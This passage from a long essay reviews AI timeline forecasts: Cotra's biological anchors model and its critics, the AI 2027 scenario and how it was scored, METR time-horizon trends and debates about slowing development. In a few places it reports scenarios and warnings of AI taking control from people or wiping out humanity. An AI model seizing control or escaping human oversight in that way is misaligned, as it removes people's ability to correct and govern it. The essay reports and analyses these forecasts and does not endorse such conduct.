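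Armstrong then sorted the forecasters into new groups:

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their dates seem to differ. AGI researchers were the most optimistic, perhaps because optimists are more likely to choose that work. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* puts the gap between them and other AI researchers in 2015 at five to about sixty years. The overall clustering looks weaker than before, since 36% of the dates now fall in a range of about 15 years instead of 10.

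Correcting other errors in the collection had less effect. It moved the average predicted date from 2040 to 2046 and left the median at 2030, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

The bigger problem is that the collection is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Of the 65 individual forecasts from it that Muehlhauser looked at, 46 came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had ties to the same futurists, and people with other contacts might have found quite different dates. The collection is still good evidence that published dates disagreed.

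### How much computing would be enough?

Muehlhauser knew of only three predicted dates for human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from comparing computers with the brain. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in about 2008, but nobody had developed human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala pointed out that this kind of argument works only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new insights.

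Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), not just to run it. Training, in which a model learns from examples, uses far more computing than answering a question. Researchers measure this computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

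Nobody knew how much a transformative model would need, so Cotra made six estimates based on biology and gave each a probability. They all assume the algorithms of 2020. The central figures here are from a summary by the research group Epoch AI, and the probabilities are Cotra's:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
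| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model learning from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model learning from tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model learning from tasks of weeks to years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
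| Evolution | As much computing as all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than all of the above | No estimate | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It may be about a second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for learning to run a long project. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

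For the neural network anchors, she multiplied three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

She assumed that the model would use about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain. The middle of the medium horizon is about 30,000 seconds, or roughly a working day. With about 10¹⁴ examples, the total is 10¹⁶ × (3 × 10⁴) × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

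Cotra also lowered her probability that a transformative model could be trained with an amount of computation that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if it could, someone would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with a massive economic effect.

### Turning a gap into a date

Cotra then estimated when a project could afford that much computing. She used three trends, which Epoch AI summarised as follows:

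- Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years.
- The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years.
- After 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

Together these give the growth in effective compute, which is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts better training data among these gains. On Cotra's trends after 2025, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year.

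The wait is then the size of the gap divided by how fast it closes. Since both are easiest to count in powers of ten, the formula uses logarithms:

years = log₁₀(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute today) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

If a transformative model needs 10³⁵ FLOP and the largest model so far used 10²³, compute must grow by a factor of 10¹². At 2.5-fold growth a year, that takes about 30 years, so counting from 2020 gives 2050.

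This example simplifies Cotra's model. She used a range of possible requirements instead of one number, expected spending to rise faster before 2025, and let the trends eventually level off. Her full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Why the growth rate was too low

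Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviewed the forecast. It put Cotra's expected growth at about 3.6-fold a year and actual growth at about 10.7-fold, based mainly on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra's largest error was in her forecast for algorithms. She had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Her forecasts for spending and prices were fairly close. She had also left out a smaller factor, that companies would run each training job for longer.

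Using the same simplified gap of twelve powers of ten, the effect on the date is large:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only the algorithms | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, the measured rate | 12 | 2032 |

The first date is earlier than 2050 because 3.6-fold growth is faster than Cotra's trends after 2025. Correcting the algorithms alone accounts for nine of the ten years' difference between the first and last rows.

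Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who took six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model. By 2019 this took 44 times less computing, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

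Cotra then assumed slower progress than the study had found, because researchers could work directly on improving an image test but could not yet do that for a transformative model. Her argument was reasonable, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. With Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, the simplified calculation gives 18 years instead of 22, so most of the error came from relying on the image study rather than from adjusting its rate.

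According to Alexander, later research found that the measured pace of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already made many of the possible gains. Estimates for language models are higher and agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, ranging from about threefold to fourfold a year.

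Even these figures may not describe a single steady trend. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many of the gains appear only in very large models. The same series of models can show exponential progress or none, depending on which older algorithm researchers compare it with. A forecaster who extends "threefold a year" for decades therefore also assumes that companies will keep building larger models.

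### One bad number or a bad method?

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound and that one bad number made the result wrong. She had expected AI to improve mainly through more computing, at a measurable pace, and so far it has. He also cited a correction by John Crox, who in 2025 put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's updated version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development. The new figures moved that version's median from 2043 to 2030.

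AGI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so he could only compare the corrected date with other people's forecasts. If those forecasts are wrong, the corrected model is wrong too. He also admitted that Cotra's estimate of the computing needed might have come out near a plausible value by luck.

That estimate matters more than he suggested. He argued that the choice of horizon makes little difference when the whole gap is twelve powers of ten, but the short and long horizons differ by five powers of ten, which is nine years of growth at 3.6-fold a year. The error in the growth rate moved the date by a similar amount, ten years.

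David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had judged how far AI was behind the brain by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of those comparisons would have given about the same answer twenty years earlier or later. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result falls by a factor of more than a billion in twenty years. A comparison that gives the same answer throughout such a change can't show how good the algorithms of 2020 were. This is a strong objection, because the formula depends on the size of the gap as well as how fast it closes.

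Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that an AI would work so differently from a brain that the amount of computing a brain does was almost no guide to how much the AI would need. He also thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first, which would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replied that no such method had appeared by early 2026, although he agreed that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders think one did appear in 2024, with models that improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply. Alexander considered that change too small to explain the forecast's error.

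Yudkowsky also suspects that what seemed reasonable to the people around Cotra shaped the answer. He argued that an institution can always produce a long report with equations, and that the report will tend to reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the institution. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a forum post from December 2025, he recalled that Open Philanthropy leaders who disagreed with Cotra's median of 30 years mostly thought AI would take longer.

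This was possible because Cotra chose the probability of each anchor by judgement, and she described one decision about the evolution anchor as "an easy fudge". But she disclosed these choices and gave her reasons, and a mistaken guess about algorithms isn't evidence of pressure. One person who replied to Yudkowsky had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and recalled asking someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion. That person refused because the organisation did not want the people it funded to copy its views, according to the commenter.

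The same commenter called the method the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others, and thought its date was too late mainly because Cotra hadn't accounted for AI speeding up research. Alexander thought this had barely begun to have an effect by early 2026, so it doesn't explain why effective compute had already grown so much faster than expected, though it may matter in future.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was too confident because Cotra gave a range for the computing needed but treated important growth rates as fixed numbers. This criticism applies even if the method is sound. Farmer and Lafond's work on prices shows that a mistake in the estimated trend adds to the error every year. Cotra's trend for algorithms came mainly from six models, and she extended it over 30 years. If she had allowed for a wide range of growth rates,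 the model would have given early dates a higher probability.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the report in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that Yudkowsky was mostly attacking assumptions it did not make. In the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explained that he used the report to set a rough upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build it, and someone may find a cheaper way before that becomes affordable. If 2050 was such a limit, the report was not wrong to give a late date. But an upper limit doesn't show whether AI will arrive in five years or thirty, and Cotra had also given a 50% date, which people used as a forecast.

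## AI 2027 and other AI forecasts scored since 2025

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI progress a few months at a time through 2027. It gives dates and numbers, so people can already check much of it. By mid-2026 AI had progressed somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, but faster than most other forecasters expected.

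### What the scenario predicted

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its AI research. Unreliable AI assistants appear in mid-2025, and AI starts to automate coding in early 2026. In mid-2026 the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. AI can do all of OpenBrain's coding by early 2027, and by the end of that year the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down in time to keep control, and a small group of company leaders and government officials ends up with most of the power.

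In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought was most likely for the big developments, such as how far governments would get involved, but had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving the particular goals they chose for the AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. With many such details, the full story was almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if its outline was right.

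While the team was writing AI 2027, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid AI self-improvement moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, another author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would be annoying. He suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, with about a one-in-five chance that AI would progress even faster.

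Several newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with its authors' newer estimates, which gave later dates. This comparison made the change look bigger than it was, and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* corrected it.

### Scoring the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario, so that 100% meant on schedule and 50% meant half as fast. The combined figure was about 65% in February, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised it to about 75% in July, when they had more data. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and averaging method.

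| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's revenue at the end of 2025, at a yearly rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| China merges its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

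The authors thought their biggest error was expecting AI to become a much more prominent issue to the public. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change.

In AI 2027, the rapid takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At the scored pace, 65% of the scenario's, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then moved the dates back by roughly another year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected growth in computing and staff to slow.

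An average can hide the most important measure. The scenario's dates depend on AI speeding up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the authors' own estimate, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, and that the figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate for April 2025. The objection is still a good one, because a company can earn more than expected without its AI doing any research. Strong revenue is therefore weak evidence that the later parts of the scenario are on schedule.

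### Dates that moved later, then sooner

The AI 2027 authors have kept an unusually full record of their forecasts. In this table, AGI means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can match the best people at almost any mental work.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
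| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later. Kokotajlo thought AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland had corrected errors in their forecasting model and had seen an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

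In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. It based its forecasts largely on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had found that time horizons were growing faster than before, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

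The second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and it had a large effect. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. In total, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group had added two methods that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. For the second, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

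The three methods in the group's full model gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be a little more confident. That is a weak reason, because he had guessed the inputs for all three, and the authors admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views. Their own forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

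Three months later, everyone who wrote the November update thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

### The report behind the November forecast

The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It found that a combined test score for Anthropic's models rose about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

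METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. A pace of 1.9 times normal is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

It was also far outside what they had expected. Less than three months earlier, they had run their model with each author's settings. Even with Kokotajlo's, which gave the fastest progress, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 came out at under 4%.

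They updated the model by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The median moved later when they also required those futures to have a smaller speed-up, 1.2 times, in May 2026. They compared this with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

When something with a 4% chance happens, it may be chance, but the forecaster should also suspect the model or the measurement. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion. Filtering the model's simulations meant relying on the few that happened to fit, even though the model had just failed an important test. The simpler methods are a useful check because most of them don't depend on the model, though several depend on METR's estimate or on figures from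 Anthropic.

The measurement is also hard to check. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace from 1.3 to 3 times normal. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.2 and 2.6 times normal. At the low end, the model's forecast would not have been badly wrong.

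### How other forecasters did

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, found that his own forecasts were mostly too slow as well.

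| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
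| AI researchers: AI solves a major unsolved maths problem | About 2054 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. The 2054 date was the median in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey question included the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize, as an example. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the one on the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

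Superforecasters had missed an earlier result. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters' Brier score on the question was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84.

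These misses are related, and a long list of them can come from a single mistake. AI began improving faster in 2024, and Todd recalled that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasters who expected it to would have done well on most of the questions and the rest would have done badly.

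Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored a survey about that year and found that respondents had, if anything, expected slightly too much progress on some tests. They predicted that the best model would score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and it reached 81%. But they expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

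Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast relied on comparisons with the brain, now works at METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the longest time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

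In November METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the forecast Cotra abandoned looks closer than its replacement. The 12-hour estimate was unreliable, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because so few of the tasks were long enough to test the model.

### Dates from AI companies

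Some company leaders' predictions have not come true by the dates they gave. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), from an unsigned website, noted that this claim was later narrowed to Anthropic alone, and that Elon Musk had predicted AGI within the next year for several years running. None of the handful of predictions it scored was a clear success.

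Todd judged the leaders less harshly, finding that anyone who had assumed their six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. The two verdicts differ mostly in how much delay they allow. A six-month prediction that comes true after 15 months is a clear miss under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used for technology forecasts, but it's a much smaller error than 28 years. Neither Todd's rule nor any other small correction would make Musk's prediction accurate, because he keeps postponing it by a year at a time.

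OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. This system would carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company met this goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic has predicted that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields will arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. It also pointed out that some of Anthropic's statements imply a probability above 50%, while others are less definite, so it is unclear how to score the company if the prediction fails.

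### From 27 hours to a working year

Many current forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons, a measure that Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated the length of task at which each model succeeds half the time. A 27-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours, not that the model works for that long.

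If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer one is:

months = doubling time × log₂(horizon needed ÷ horizon now)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the 27-hour figure in November and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months. Going from 27 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) would take 2.6 doublings, and going to a working year (about 2,000 hours) would take 6.2.

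| Horizon needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | About 9 months, in late summer 2027 | About 18 months, in mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | About 22 months, in autumn 2028 | About 44 months, in mid-2030 |

The dates are almost three years apart, although all are based on the same measurement. The doubling time has been falling. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and predicted that the gains would slow once this used a sizeable share of companies'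 computing. By November 2026, METR's estimates showed no slowdown.

Errors in the starting horizon matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings of people were systematically off. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about four months on the fast trend and eight on the slow one.

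A steady doubling of AI time horizons may still not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to check how much harder longer tasks are for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that range by early 2025, so its flat difficulty may explain some of the growth in time horizons before then, but not since.

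### What time horizon would be enough?

Nobody has established what time horizon AI would need to replace researchers or programmers. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave this as a main reason for adding other methods, and said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Cotra argued that AI might be able to complete large projects even if it could reliably do only fairly short tasks. An hour's work on a single bug is nearly impossible to split among several people, because whoever fixes it has to keep the whole problem in mind. But a project that takes years almost always breaks down into smaller pieces. If AI could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some AIs might manage a large project while others did the pieces. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project. But she thought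 it might work for surprisingly many software projects.

Others think that even a very long horizon would not be enough, because the tests favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can automatically check answers and use the results for training. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Choosing which research to do next is more like these tasks than like fixing a bug.

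Data from inside AI companies also suggest later dates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. That implies a horizon of roughly 3 hours at 50% success, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Starting from 3 hours instead of 27 adds 3.2 doublings, which would take about 11 months on the fast trend and 22 on the slow one.

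In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% success and found a much larger gap. Estimates based on tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures from real work for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the tests implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

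The comparison at 80% is less reliable, though, because some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible. If 15% are, a model has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it may do that only when the tasks are very short. Anthropic may also be ahead of both companies, but it has not published similar data. The gap at 50% is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that forecasters should not treat a 27-hour horizon on tests as 27 hours of ordinary research.

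### Disagreement at the end of 2026

Current forecasts vary very widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives this century. But the panel answered before METR's November report, and AGI as defined for the panel is a broader milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to do AI research.

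Even people who took that report seriously disagreed about what it implied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argued that the report should not have changed people's minds so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano warned that AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months.

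Naam thought real-world data contradicted forecasts of imminent superintelligence. This disagreement is partly about how fast AI is improving on tests, but more about how much we can infer from the tests about research, which new test scores alone won't settle.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 will be due for scoring in about a year. It may be hard to score, because their milestone depends on whether a company would prefer AIs to the best human researchers, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

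## Whether this record is a reason to distrust AI timelines

Clairaut's date for the return of Halley's Comet was right to within about a month, but most of the other dates people have set were badly wrong. Four questions help to explain the difference:

| Case | Tested law or fitted trend? | Does the system stay the same? | Can people's reactions change the outcome? | Is it clear what would count as the event? |
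|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halley's Comet | Tested law | Yes | No | Yes |
| End of the world in 1844 or 2011 | Neither | Nobody can check | No | Yes |
| Infinite population in 2026 | Fitted trend | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recessions and crashes | Past patterns and judgement | No | Yes | Recessions yes, crashes less so |
| Fall of the Soviet Union | Mostly judgement | No | Yes | Fairly |
| Earlier technologies | Tested trends for some prices, judgement for most inventions | Sometimes | Yes, mainly through funding | Sometimes |
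| Human-level AI, dates given from 1957 to 2020 | Judgement, later fitted trends | No | Yes | Rarely |
| AI forecasts since 2025 | Fitted trends and judgement | No | Yes | Partly |

Only the comet prediction does well on every question. Naming a clear event doesn't make a prediction reliable, since Miller and von Foerster's team both said exactly what would happen. Extrapolating a trend can be fairly reliable if people have tested the method on past data, as Farmer and Lafond did with prices, but the margins of error are still wide.

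Current AI forecasts have a much better basis than Miller's, because forecasters can measure what AI does and name the level they expect it to reach. But forecasters have no tested law to rely on. METR's time horizons have kept growing since it introduced them in March 2025, which is evidence for the trend, but their doubling time has roughly halved. AI also now does some of the research that improves AI, so the system is changing as it grows.

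### How people could move the date

Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a conditional prediction in Popper's sense, and they want the condition to fail. They called for a pause or a much slower pace in the same post, and several of them also wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Their dates for very powerful AI therefore differ by more than a decade depending on what people decide to do.

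People have begun to react to such forecasts. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in late July asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up, though he still expected progress to feel fast (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

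Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described one of them as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over improving AI. Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) disagreed in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He wanted a pause as soon as possible and then an international deal, because he thought making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China.

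A forecast that assumes no slowdown can be much higher than the forecaster's overall estimate. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a milestone will arrive in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. The overall chance is then:

0.75 × 0.60 = 45%

This person thinks the milestone is likely to arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but that overall it probably won't arrive that year. If a slowdown does happen, nobody will be able to tell whether the conditional forecast was right. The 1976 plan for a fusion reactor can't be checked either, because it never received its funding.

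A slowdown in progress would delay the date less than a halt would, but the delay could still be large. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach the length of a working year in autumn 2028. If new rules or a shortage of money halved that pace from now on, they would reach it in summer 2030.

Warnings can also speed AI up. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions of imminent superintelligence inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Amodei and others to found the companies now building it. If he is right, the predictions altered their own outcome by hastening the event they were meant to prevent.

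### The argument from failed doomsdays

Many people distrust predicted dates for AI because earlier predictions of doom failed. Landau-Taylor's essay is a strong version of this argument because it both lists such predictions and explains how they spread.

He found almost no popular fear before the First World War that technology would end civilisation. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. After 1918 many people feared that new weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter and global warming, and now many fear AI.

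Palladium's account of a typical scare has three stages:

1. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. This part is usually sound.
2. Some of them argue that it could happen within a decade or two, using weaker assumptions. The careful ones say that this is only a model or one possible scenario.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the vivid version without the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, and nobody announces that the danger has passed.

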